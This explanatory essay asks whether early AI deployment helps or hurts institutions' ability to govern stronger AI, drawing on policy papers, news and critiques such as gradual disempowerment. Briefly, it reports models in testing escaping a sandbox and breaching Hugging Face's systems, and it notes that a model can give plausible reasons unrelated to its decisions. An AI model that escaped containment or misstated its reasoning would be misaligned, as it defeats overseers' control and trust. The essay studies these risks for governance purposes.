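# Does widespread early AI deployment strengthen or weaken institutions' capacity to govern stronger AI?

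## The question and how it can be judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) that reads, writes and carries out tasks on a computer is already widely used in private firms and in government. Many researchers expect later systems to be dangerous enough to need much stricter rules than any now in force. It is an open question whether this early use leaves governments, regulators, courts and the public better or worse able to govern those later systems. The question is hard to settle partly because regulators and the people trying to sway them can use the same kind of model.

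When a bank issues a security that it wants to count towards its required capital, supervisors have to check the contract against the capital rules, and both texts are long. Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026), in *Supervisory screening with large language models*, gave the initial comparison to a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to analyse and produce language. They ran it five times on each contract from ten large European banks and kept the 79 differences that appeared in at least four runs for experts to judge. They also gave it older contracts from Credit Suisse and India's Yes Bank with the names removed. For both banks, every run flagged wording that later became the subject of a legal dispute. We still don't know how many important differences the model misses, and supervisors would need to know that before relying on it.

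Lobbyists can buy similar tools. In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality around Los Angeles rejected rules that would have steered households from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten. A consultant with ties to the gas industry had hired CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, to generate the emails, as Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, but only five replied, too few to settle much. Three of them knew nothing about their letters.

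### Earlier and stronger AI

Earlier AI means widely used systems below the capability level at which much stricter governance seems necessary. Stronger AI means future systems above that level, whose misuse, failure or escape from human control could cause very great harm. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given date. Deployment is making a system available for real use, and adoption is what people and organisations then do with it.

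There is no agreed line between earlier and stronger AI. Some existing rules set it by the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, points out that developers can now also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold misses. AI companies draw their own lines, and these differ. In the 2025 versions of their safety policies, OpenAI reserved its top tier for models that could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, while Anthropic had not yet defined its levels from the fourth upwards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concedes that definitions are difficult even at the frontier.

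Current systems may also be closer to the line than the phrase "future systems" suggests. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. A system that nearly all its users treat as ordinary office software can therefore already be near the point where stricter control looks necessary in one narrow field.

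### Five parts of governing capacity

Governing capacity is an institution's ability to understand a technology, decide about it, enforce the decision and keep public consent. Scholars have not agreed on a definition, and *Mapping scientific research on policy capacity* found the field fragmented among state capacity, administrative capacity, governance capacity and other near-synonyms. In Katsoni's summary, one established scheme, by Wu, Ramesh and Howlett, separates the skill to analyse a problem, the means to carry out a policy and the ability to win and hold political support. For AI, a division into five parts is more useful because the evidence on each part comes from different sources.

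A regulator first has to know what AI systems can do, who is using them and what is likely to arrive next. Developers hold much of this knowledge. They know what went into a model and how it performed on internal tests, and they often have commercial reasons not to share this information. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) urges regulators to forecast how the technology could change and to build monitoring that still works if progress takes a different route.

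Technical expertise is the ability to make sense of that information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a severe shortage of AI specialists in the US federal government, which cannot match industry pay, and adds that the knowledge an agency does collect can quickly become outdated. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, notes that a regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to use them.

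People and organisations can also lose their own expertise by relying on AI tools, which is called deskilling. Bengio and colleagues give the example of clinicians whose ability to spot tumours unaided was about 6% lower after some months of working with AI. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI.

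An institution's capacity to govern depends partly on how much work it can handle, a limit that is easy to overlook until it is reached. In 2025 São Paulo began letting neighbourhood councils appeal when city officials ruled a residents' budget proposal unworkable. The councils filed 217 appeals, and a staff of seven could not examine them all thoroughly in the time allowed, according to *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (Sousa, Silva and colleagues, 2025). AI can add to an institution's workload, but it can also increase the amount of work the institution can handle. Britain's competition regulator has built AI agents that go through online purchases as a shopper would, looking for tricks such as fees that appear only at the checkout. With their help it has opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to a hundred more, according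 to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF, 2026), a group of four UK regulators. In a pilot at another member, the Financial Conduct Authority, an AI model read web pages imperfectly and people still had to check the results.

Independence is the ability to reach a judgement without relying on the firms being judged. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores oversight bodies on independence, legal authority, money and staff. Firms can teach a regulator a great deal, but *Law Proofing the Future* notes that their expertise comes mixed with self-interest. Supplier dependence, a state's reliance on AI companies that it must also regulate, gives those companies practical leverage over the state. Tran writes that leaving a cloud provider can involve rewriting applications, moving large datasets, rebuilding customised models and retraining staff. A government in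 that position keeps its full legal authority over a service but may have no workable way to change who runs it.

The last part is public attention and consent. Elected governments seldom work on a problem that voters ignore, and strict rules will not survive long if the public considers them illegitimate. Tran insists on keeping this separate from technical ability, because a combined score would let strength in one hide weakness in the other. The flood of letters in Los Angeles is more relevant to consent than to workload, because board members could no longer tell what residents wanted.

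One part of an institution's capacity to govern AI can improve while another gets worse. An agency that buys a model from a company it regulates may process twice as many filings but find it harder to fine that company. Some statistical evidence suggests that the parts of capacity don't always improve together. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares data across countries and years, and finds that better online public services were associated with a lower chance that any AI incident would become publicly visible a year later. That might mean there were fewer failures, or just that outsiders saw fewer of them. The estimate is borderline statistically significant, and the paper treats it as a check on whether its theory is plausible. Even so, it is a reason to distrust any single score for capacity.

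### Better or worse than what?

Judging whether early deployment strengthens or weakens institutions' capacity to govern stronger AI requires comparing it with an alternative. There are at least three: later deployment, restricted deployment, and the same deployment with better-prepared institutions.

Suppose that a country's lobbyists and agencies get the same language model in the same year. Had the model arrived five years later, the agencies would have had five quieter years but less practice, and the first model they faced might have been much stronger. Iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successively stronger systems so that developers and society learn from each, rests on this comparison. Had the developer instead supplied only vetted users, such as bank supervisors, the agencies might have kept the tool and avoided much of the flood of comments, though the public would have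 learned less about what AI can do. And if the agencies had checked senders' identities from the start, the same release might have done little damage. The Los Angeles regulator is considering a secure portal for comments only now, after the event. In this last comparison, the damage comes from the lack of preparation, which weakens the case for delaying deployment unless agencies rarely prepare in time.

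Two people can agree on every fact and still give opposite answers, because they compare early deployment with different alternatives. Someone who thinks powerful systems would otherwise arrive late and suddenly will tend to favour early use, while someone who thinks restriction or preparation was achievable will conclude from the same record that early use left institutions worse off.

The answer also depends on who is using AI, because adoption by government and adoption by society can have opposite effects. Regulated firms already have tools that regulators cannot match, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), and advanced AI may widen that gap. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, has a similar worry and argues that the US government should adopt AI steadily and soon. Agencies that start early have time to train staff, test systems and build some of their own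 tools, while agencies that hold back may have to automate in a hurry during a crisis, with more powerful systems and less bargaining power over suppliers. This argument supports government keeping up once society is using AI, but it doesn't show that society's early use was good for government in the first place. Vaintrob also lists ways government adoption could backfire, such as weakening oversight of AI companies or causing officials to grow used to the risks.

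Deployment may also change how soon stronger AI arrives. Paying customers help finance the next model, and Vaintrob expects that government purchases would probably raise investment in AI development too. This can have a large effect on readiness. In an invented example, an agency would be ready for stronger AI in six years if deployment were slow, and stronger AI would arrive in seven. Wide deployment teaches the agency faster, so it would be ready in five years, but stronger AI would arrive in four. The agency would then be ready a year late instead of a year early, though a study that measured only its learning would count wide deployment as a success.

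### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until action may be too late. Early rules may be useless or harmful, and hard to remove once in place. Waiting for firm proof can leave people exposed to harms rules would have prevented. The dilemma is sharp for AI because models improve from month to month while a major law usually takes years, companies hold much of the relevant information, and tests before release poorly predict what a model does in real use.

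Early deployment affects both sides of this dilemma. Real use produces evidence that no laboratory can, which ought to shorten the wait. Meanwhile, firms, agencies and voters build habits and interests around the systems, which makes late action harder. Evidence is also useful only if somebody collects it and it reaches people who can act on it, such as regulators, and the record on this is discouraging. Bengio and colleagues counted almost a billion people already using general-purpose AI, but found that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it difficult to tell how well current safety practices reduce risk.

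Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies manage the dilemma by deciding in advance which incidents or new AI abilities will trigger tighter controls, then reviewing the arrangement every three or six months. The proposal is sensible but untested, and it depends on much of the capacity in question, since an agency can't use a new ability as a trigger unless it has people who can recognise it.

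### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can identify how early use might help or harm, and the conditions under which either effect would outweigh the other, but not how large the effects are.

Trials are the best source for judging how large an effect is and whether AI caused it, because they include a comparison group without the tool, whose results show what would have happened anyway. In the finding about clinicians, for example, a drop in skill between one month and a later one might come from the AI or from a change in staff, patients or workload, and a before-and-after figure alone cannot separate these causes. But a trial usually covers one task for a short time, so it can show that officials draft faster with a model without showing that their ministry governs better.

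Researchers can use administrative records to see what institutions have bought and used. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) combines agencies' lists of AI uses with federal jobs data, official memoranda and interviews, and finds that adoption has sped up but is still concentrated in a few large agencies. Such records are useful for counting purchases and uses, but they provide little evidence of whether decisions improved.

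Case reports describe institutions under real pressure, where many things happen at once. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that, besides the emails, the Los Angeles board faced opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's warning of a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The emails may have tipped the 7–5 vote, but we can't observe how the board would have voted without them.

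Surveys are the natural way to study public attention, and they can also track adoption. Gallup found that federal and state employees rapidly took up AI over two years, though the public sector still lagged behind leading private industries. But people's survey answers about their AI use or worries may differ from how they work or vote.

No study answers the whole question, and none could at present, because stronger AI in the full sense does not exist yet and no society held back earlier AI to provide a comparison. Some of the most important factors have barely been observed. Tran reviewed indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and found that they leave largely unmeasured whether institutions correct a mistaken commitment to a technology and whether they could still abandon it. It is just as uncertain whether effects on individuals carry over to institutions.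 Some researchers argue that weaker human judgement could in time impair the oversight of AI in critical sectors and so erode institutional accountability. Bengio and colleagues call that possibility "highly speculative" and note that methods for detecting such an effect do not yet exist.

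## Arguments that early deployment prepares institutions

The arguments for early deployment share the idea that people govern a technology better once they have experience with it, and that gaining this experience is less risky while the technology is weak. They differ on where the experience comes from and what gives institutions time to use it.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explained why it releases models in steps in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). AGI, artificial general intelligence, means in that essay AI that is generally smarter than humans. The argument rests on roughly these premises:

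1. Stronger AI will arrive through a series of increasingly capable systems, so experience with one is useful for the next.
2. Real use teaches people things that they could not have worked out in advance. OpenAI adds that most expert predictions have been wrong so far.
3. Mistakes with early systems do limited damage, so society can decide what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low".
4. People have enough time between releases to understand a system, adapt the economy and pass rules. OpenAI assumes this more than it argues for it.
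5. If the dangers of release come to outweigh the benefits, the developer will change course.

The argument for early deployment depends largely on progress being gradual. In a 2025 restatement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argued that if AI improves continuously, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps safety. It said that if AI were instead to jump suddenly from toy problems to world-changing ones, the best preparation would be to treat today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect such a jump, which was why it initially withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

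Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history. He wrote on X that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, and that none of its caution depended on expecting a jump. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, also reported Brundage's worry that a company that sees its past caution as a mistake may demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it holds anything back. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, but he doubted that OpenAI's models would always change so little.

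The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (Mowshowitz, 2025) lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 as plausible past jumps in capability. He most fears a jump at which existing safeguards stop working just as the model becomes capable enough for a failure to be disastrous.

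Other critics think the argument is sound but supports a much slower pace. Alexander (2023) argued in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that if society needs time to adapt, a developer should release a model, wait until society has adapted and safety researchers have learned what they can, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, with GPT-4 due within months. OpenAI's reasoning counts against building AI in secret and releasing it all at once but doesn't justify going at full speed.

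A similar objection is that new models arrive faster than society can adapt. A degree takes three to six years, people change jobs every five to ten, and large government projects take two to ten. Society might need five to ten years to adapt to ChatGPT, yet a stronger model followed in about three months. These figures are guesses, and periods of adaptation can overlap. A firm that ignored one model can start with its successor, much as some countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. Regulators are less able to skip a model because they have to deal with whatever the public is using.

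OpenAI still accepts that adaptation takes time. Its chief executive wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that society has to understand and integrate each successive level of capability. Yet the gaps between releases that year were short. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that in late June OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to customers the US government had cleared. The public release followed on 9 July (Fortune, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra came eight weeks later.

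It is also no longer clear that the stakes are low. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses so that they could fix their weaknesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). This is some evidence that a developer will change course as risks rise, although OpenAI did so with GPT-5.6 only under government pressure.

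The argument for iterative deployment would be much weaker if institutions were as unprepared for each generation of models as they had been for the last. In September 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's own chief scientist warned that no one is prepared for the consequences of AI development (Cawley, 2026, *'No one is prepared for the consequences'*). This is some evidence against the argument, but institutions can be unprepared and still be better prepared than they would have been without those four years. A more direct test is whether the rules and safeguards that people developed for one generation worked on the next.

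### Capability overhang

A capability overhang is a gap between what AI could already do and what society has seen it do. The gap is dangerous because it can close suddenly. If somebody finds an easy way to get much more out of existing models, institutions have to respond to years of progress at once. Early release might keep the gap small.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied this idea to agents, programs in which a language model breaks a task into steps and carries them out. Companies were then spending billions on larger models. Christiano argued that if they spent only millions on agents, a small extra investment could produce a large jump in performance. He compared such neglected improvements to "dry tinder".

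Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. The speedup is worthwhile if the time regained later is worth more than the time lost now. At his guess of half a day, a later day must be worth more than two days now. For technical safety work, he valued a later day at about two days now, which would only break even, and often at much more. He thought the value of time for policy was rising steeply because governments react to what AI can do. He judged one extra day in 2023 to be worth far more than two a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. If a later day were worth four days now, the half-day regained would be worth twice the day lost.

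The calculation works only for neglected kinds of progress. Speeding up everything by a day brings stronger AI a day closer, with no offsetting benefit. Large developers now build agents themselves, so the 2023 estimate can't be applied today. Even in 2023, Christiano was unsure whether faster progress on agents was good overall, and he advised against pursuing it as a safety strategy.

He was more confident about the benefits of publishing what models can do. His "wild guess" was that they were five to ten times as large as the harm from any faster progress, partly because the people who build models already know what the models can do and outsiders don't. This supports early deployment only indirectly, because a government can learn about a model from published tests before the public has access to it.

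Alexander considers a related argument, that a frightening but limited AI failure would be more useful five years before extremely dangerous systems arrive than five months before. Faster progress now might widen that interval. He is sceptical of all such plans to give up time now to gain it later, because they depend on companies becoming careful and governments responding sensibly once the stakes are high.

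In 2026 OpenAI began to use "capability overhang" in another sense. In *AI for self empowerment* (2026) it means the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. Osborne (2026), OpenAI's head of work with governments, reported in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that a typical power user uses about seven times as much of the models' advanced "thinking" as a typical user. OpenAI has a commercial interest in closing this gap, and heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that the company's figures don't show that heavier use makes a country more productive. Use also doesn't measure awareness, because an official can learn from a good test report that a model can hack computers without ever using it to do so.

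Three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense". That is evidence against the view that release alone keeps society informed. A finding that officials in countries with heavy AI use were just as surprised by new capabilities as officials elsewhere would be stronger evidence against the overhang argument.

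### Government's own use of AI

Governments can also gain experience by using AI themselves. Vaintrob gives three reasons for the US government to start early. First, AI may create problems faster than officials can understand them without its help, so she would like the federal standards institute, for example, to use AI to test new models quickly. Second, companies and lobby groups that use AI well will gain money and influence, and an elected government that falls behind may struggle to oversee them. Power could also shift within government, as well-equipped agencies take over responsibilities from others. Third, automating in a hurry during a crisis would be dangerous.

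Such a crisis might begin with a humiliating hack of government systems, after which a president demands modernisation within months. This seems more likely than it did in 2025. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026), an OpenAI employee giving his own views, described an urgent effort to deal with critical flaws that frontier AI had found in core internet infrastructure. He expects governments to make much of their AI policy during overlapping emergencies of this kind. That makes a rush to adopt AI more plausible, though he gives no example of an agency that has rushed to adopt it.

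Vaintrob expects the government's disadvantage to grow even if the government stays the same number of years behind AI firms. Suppose AI's capability doubles every year and an agency always uses last year's model. When the newest model scores 2 on some scale, the agency's model scores 1. Three years later, the scores are 16 and 8. The agency's model is still half as capable as the newest one, but the gap has grown from 1 point to 8.

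Vaintrob concedes that adoption carries large risks. People who control a government's AI systems could use them to reach sensitive data, or build in behaviour that later officials find hard to change. Automated military systems could escalate a conflict, and other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Careful preparation would reduce these risks but not remove them. She therefore rejects a general choice between fast and slow adoption, and favours measures that make it both quicker and safer, such as hiring technical staff. She also wants outside teams of experts ready to help if the government has to automate in a rush.

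One reader objected that she had misidentified the main obstacle, because governments lack the will to regulate AI more than the competence, and officials who rely on AI every day will be even less willing to restrict it. As an example, the reader cited California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier AI safety that the reader considered competent enough but the governor vetoed. The reader also said she gave no evidence for the claim that gradual adoption is safer than a late rush. A fair reply is that regulation needs both will and competence, and that a government with no expertise of its own would depend even more on its suppliers. The objection about will is harder to answer, because adoption could improve an agency's expertise while weakening its independence.

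Vaintrob described slow adoption in early 2025, and only part of her account still holds. Brookings and Gallup have since found rapid growth in adoption, but government still trails the leading private industries and still has a shortage of specialists, one of the barriers she listed. Her prediction that the gap will widen is unproven.

She also expected government to lose bargaining power as a customer, but a state has powers that other customers lack. Fortune reported that export controls forced Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026, and that the government lifted the controls after talks in which the company added cybersecurity safeguards.

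Vaintrob's case would be much weaker if early adopters of AI among agencies proved no better at testing AI products than late adopters, or if early adopters became reluctant to penalise their suppliers.

### Slow diffusion

Institutions may have time to adapt even if developers never slow down. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between new AI methods, products that use them, and diffusion, which is the spread of use through society. Methods can improve suddenly, but most effects come through use, which spreads only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take decades.

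Proponents of early deployment cite electricity as their main precedent. Its productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Generative AI's use at work also looked limited in August 2024, when 40% of US adults used the technology but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

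Diffusion is even slower where errors can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimates of criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an example of why caution is needed. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which partly gave away the answer.

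If this account is right, the complaint that models change faster than institutions is weaker. A regulator that needs five years to adapt is in less trouble if the industry it regulates needs ten. Altman has moved towards this view, saying in August 2026 that changing people's behaviour "is much harder than the tech nerds realize" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time*).

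Slow diffusion offers little protection against harms that need only a few users. A hacker can use a model like Astra before hospitals have reorganised their work. Some harms can even occur before deployment. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI models still in testing escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise mainly from deployment. The extra time is also unevenly shared, because old computers and complicated purchasing rules hold back agencies but not lobbying firms.

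OpenAI conceded in 2025 that typical regulation may not be able to do much if superintelligence arrives and spreads at unprecedented speed, though ordinary policy tools should work if AI develops like earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction proved wrong, it could count against their wider view. Their claim about time would be weakened most if a field such as medicine or criminal justice handed important decisions to new models within a year or two of release.

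### Delegating some governance to AI

If stronger AI outpaces officials, they may have to delegate some of the work of governing it to AI. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, which controls how expert agencies use the powers that legislatures give them. People who delegate decisions to AI face two problems that also arise with these agencies. The agencies know more about their subjects than the legislators and judges who oversee them, and they sometimes drift from their purpose or come under the influence of industry.

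In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be especially explicit about questions of major importance. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI, giving it clear, narrow tasks and keeping people closely involved in decisions such as how the military may use autonomous systems. Judges who can't tell whether an agency's technical answer is correct can still check that the agency considered the evidence, consulted the public and gave its true reasons. AI systems could face the same requirements. A model might, for instance, research and propose a threshold for triggering a full risk evaluation, which an accountable person would then accept or reject.

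Although Caputo doesn't argue for early deployment as such, an agency that starts with earlier AI can learn which tasks are safe to delegate, and which checks catch mistakes, while its staff can still verify the work. That experience will help with stronger AI only if the same checks work on decisions that nobody can verify directly.

The requirement to give reasons may be the hardest to transfer to AI, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that had no bearing on its decision. Caputo hopes that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, will eventually give overseers more insight into AI than they have into human agencies. He calls his analysis preliminary, and administrative law is changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws they administer. An experiment could test the central idea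 by giving some reviewers a model's decisions and others the same decisions with its reasons. The case for delegation would be much weaker if the reviewers who saw the reasons caught no more bad decisions, or trusted the model more without judging it better.

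## Arguments that early deployment weakens institutions

The case for early deployment depends on institutions keeping their skills, authority and public support while they learn about AI. Critics doubt that they will. Some think that using AI weakens the institutions that are supposed to be learning from it. Others think that it makes governments less dependent on the people they serve, or that it leads to stronger AI sooner.

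### Expertise, decisions and human contact

The bluntest version of this argument is *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), in which Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or law, many of them unwritten, and distinguish it from organisations such as hospitals and courts, which put those norms into practice. An institution lasts because people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence, and because its members can argue about the rules and slowly change them. On this definition, AI could help a court clear its cases faster and still weaken the law, if people stopped accepting the court's decisions.

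The argument relies on the idea of an affordance, a feature of an object that encourages some uses and discourages others, as the shape of a mug encourages people to lift it. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI's affordances lead people to hand over work and judgement in ways that damage expertise, decision-making and human relationships.

They argue that expertise suffers whether a model is right or wrong. When a model does a job well enough, financial pressure pushes managers to replace people with it. Employees then stop passing their knowledge on to successors, and the people displaced lose practice. When the model is wrong, its mistakes spread unless somebody finds and corrects them. Researchers have measured some loss of skill among AI users, such as the clinicians mentioned earlier. But the financial pressure comes from outside the model, and an agency could have trainees work through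 cases unaided before they see the model's answer, which would probably preserve more of their skill.

Hartzog and Silbey also say that AI can only look backwards, because it learns from existing data, and that it rarely produces original ideas. This is hard to reconcile with Astra's ability to find unknown software flaws. A narrower and more convincing claim is that a model that learned from past cases can go wrong when circumstances change, and that an agency that has let its experts go may not notice.

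They say AI short-circuits decisions when it removes the points at which people reflect on a rule or contest it. In one of their examples, an insurer uses AI to choose which medical bills to pay, and a patient may learn that care now costs more but not why. In another, a taxpayer gets a bill for $100,000 in back taxes because an AI system found the debt, and nobody in government knows exactly how it did. They argue that even a correct bill would be illegitimate, because the taxpayer can't challenge reasons that nobody can give.

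The tax example depends on the agency treating the model's output as the decision. The agency could instead use AI to select returns for checking, then have an officer calculate the debt from the records and explain it. Hartzog and Silbey discuss a similar proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, under which named people stay accountable, staff can verify that the AI works, and agencies avoid AI where it would harm their legitimacy. They reply that people weaken such protections when they have strong incentives to make money or finish quickly, and that nobody should expect whole populations to resist those temptations indefinitely.

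Their point about dissent is harder to address with a procedure. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a system error. Whistleblowers likewise risk their jobs to challenge superiors. A model has nothing at stake and no standing in the hierarchy, so replacing officials with AI removes people who might refuse. A human reviewer would restore this check only with the time and authority to say no.

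The argument about isolation has the least evidence about institutions. Hartzog and Silbey argue that time with agreeable chatbots replaces time with other people, and that people get worse at handling the disagreements through which institutions adapt. They cite a study of "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. Of the recipients, 54% came to see the colleague who sent it as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. They report no comparison with colleagues who sent equally bad work of their own. They also rely on the political scientist Robert Putnam's account of Americans withdrawing from civic life, but Putnam says that decline began around the 1960s.

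Hartzog and Silbey argue that the harm comes from AI used as its makers designed it. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, reports them as saying that in most instances the technology is working exactly as intended. Yet they conclude by warning about "ubiquitous and indiscreet deployment", which is a complaint about how AI is used, not how it is designed. Their main example from government is the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which used AI to monitor federal employees and combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. Political leaders chose those uses, and other leaders could have used the same models differently.

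Their supporters and interviewers have also raised limits to the claim about design. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the article but thinks its criticism applies to current approaches, not to every possible kind of AI. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast, discussed the case for building tools for particular institutions instead of deploying general-purpose ones. If a tool built for one court avoided most of the harm, AI as such would not be the cause. A study of the legal industry by AI as Normal Technology similarly argues that the outcome depends on how institutions respond. Some responses would make legal help better and easier to get, while others would only make legal documents cheaper to produce.

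The article makes a stronger case about incentives than about design. It gives good reasons to think that many organisations will use AI carelessly, but not that careful use would fail. If the harm comes mostly from incentives, governments could prevent much of it through rules and preparation, without delaying deployment. If it comes from the design of current systems, a delay would help only if developers used the time to build something different. Hartzog and Silbey recommend banning a few practices outright, such as facial recognition surveillance, along with local action and reforms to corporate governance and elections. The podcast discussed how modest these remedies look compared with the problem the article describes.

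Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that the article never says what it is comparing AI with. He argues, in an abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, that it implicitly compares AI with institutions as they ought to work. Someone who can't afford a lawyer is choosing between imperfect AI help and no help, so comparing AI with a competent lawyer is misleading. Perlman is right about that person, but a tool can help each person who uses it and still leave a profession with fewer experts in ten years. Comparing individual cases would not reveal that loss.

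Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the law site Jotwell in April 2026, thinks the comparison is somewhat beside the point, because Perlman is weighing harms against benefits while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as arguing for precaution against an irreversible loss. Horwitz himself questions how much of the decline in institutions AI has caused. Trust in them was already falling, and their leaders had already stopped defending their rules. In 2020, for example, the publisher of the *New York Times* gave way to reporters who had no formal say over its opinion pages. On this view, AI speeds up a decline that was already under way. That would make AI's own contribution difficult to measure, but speeding up the decline still does damage, and weak institutions may be less able to withstand it.

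### Institutions that need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that could arise even if every AI system did its job well. They argue that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Second, economies and governments can't run without people, so they have to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The second reason is easy to miss because every society so far has needed people to run it.

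A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and it needs most people to obey the law without coercion. The need for an educated workforce and a motivated army gave governments reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens. Their citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and their governments can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal.

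AI could weaken the ties between a government and its citizens one at a time. As AI systems produce more of a country's income, the government collects more tax from AI profits and less from wages. As they take over surveillance and policing, it relies on fewer officers who might refuse an order. As they draft and interpret laws, citizens find it harder to understand or contest the rules. Crime might fall, services might improve, and elections would continue, but citizens would have less leverage over the government. For example, if automation cut the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on people's work from 80% to 20%, a complete strike would cost the government one fifth of its revenue instead of four fifths.

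Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms and states to replace people with AI. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. They also argue that using one part of society to repair another can move the problem instead of solving it. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they rely on a state that no longer depends on their work.

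Most of this concerns stronger AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the share of US output that pays for labour has stayed around 60% for over a century, so the dependence they describe was still in place when they wrote. But skills could start to decline much earlier. If firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in the skill, even before AI can do the work. An audit office might stop training auditors because of a forecast, then have too few to check the AI that replaced them. Early deployment could encourage this by making the forecast more believable.

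In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, Tom Davidson accepts that wages might disappear but does not accept that humanity would lose economic power. He argues that income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and that AI could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own income, governments could tax it. Davidson also doubts that the heads of leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control. They are few enough to coordinate, and if their AI was truthful, it would warn them.

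Davidson finds the argument convincing only when it involves AI that doesn't do what people want or ends with a small group of people in power. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes. His reply has some force on human extinction, but he concedes a good deal about governing capacity, because a state that answers to a few owners and officials already has much less need for public consent.

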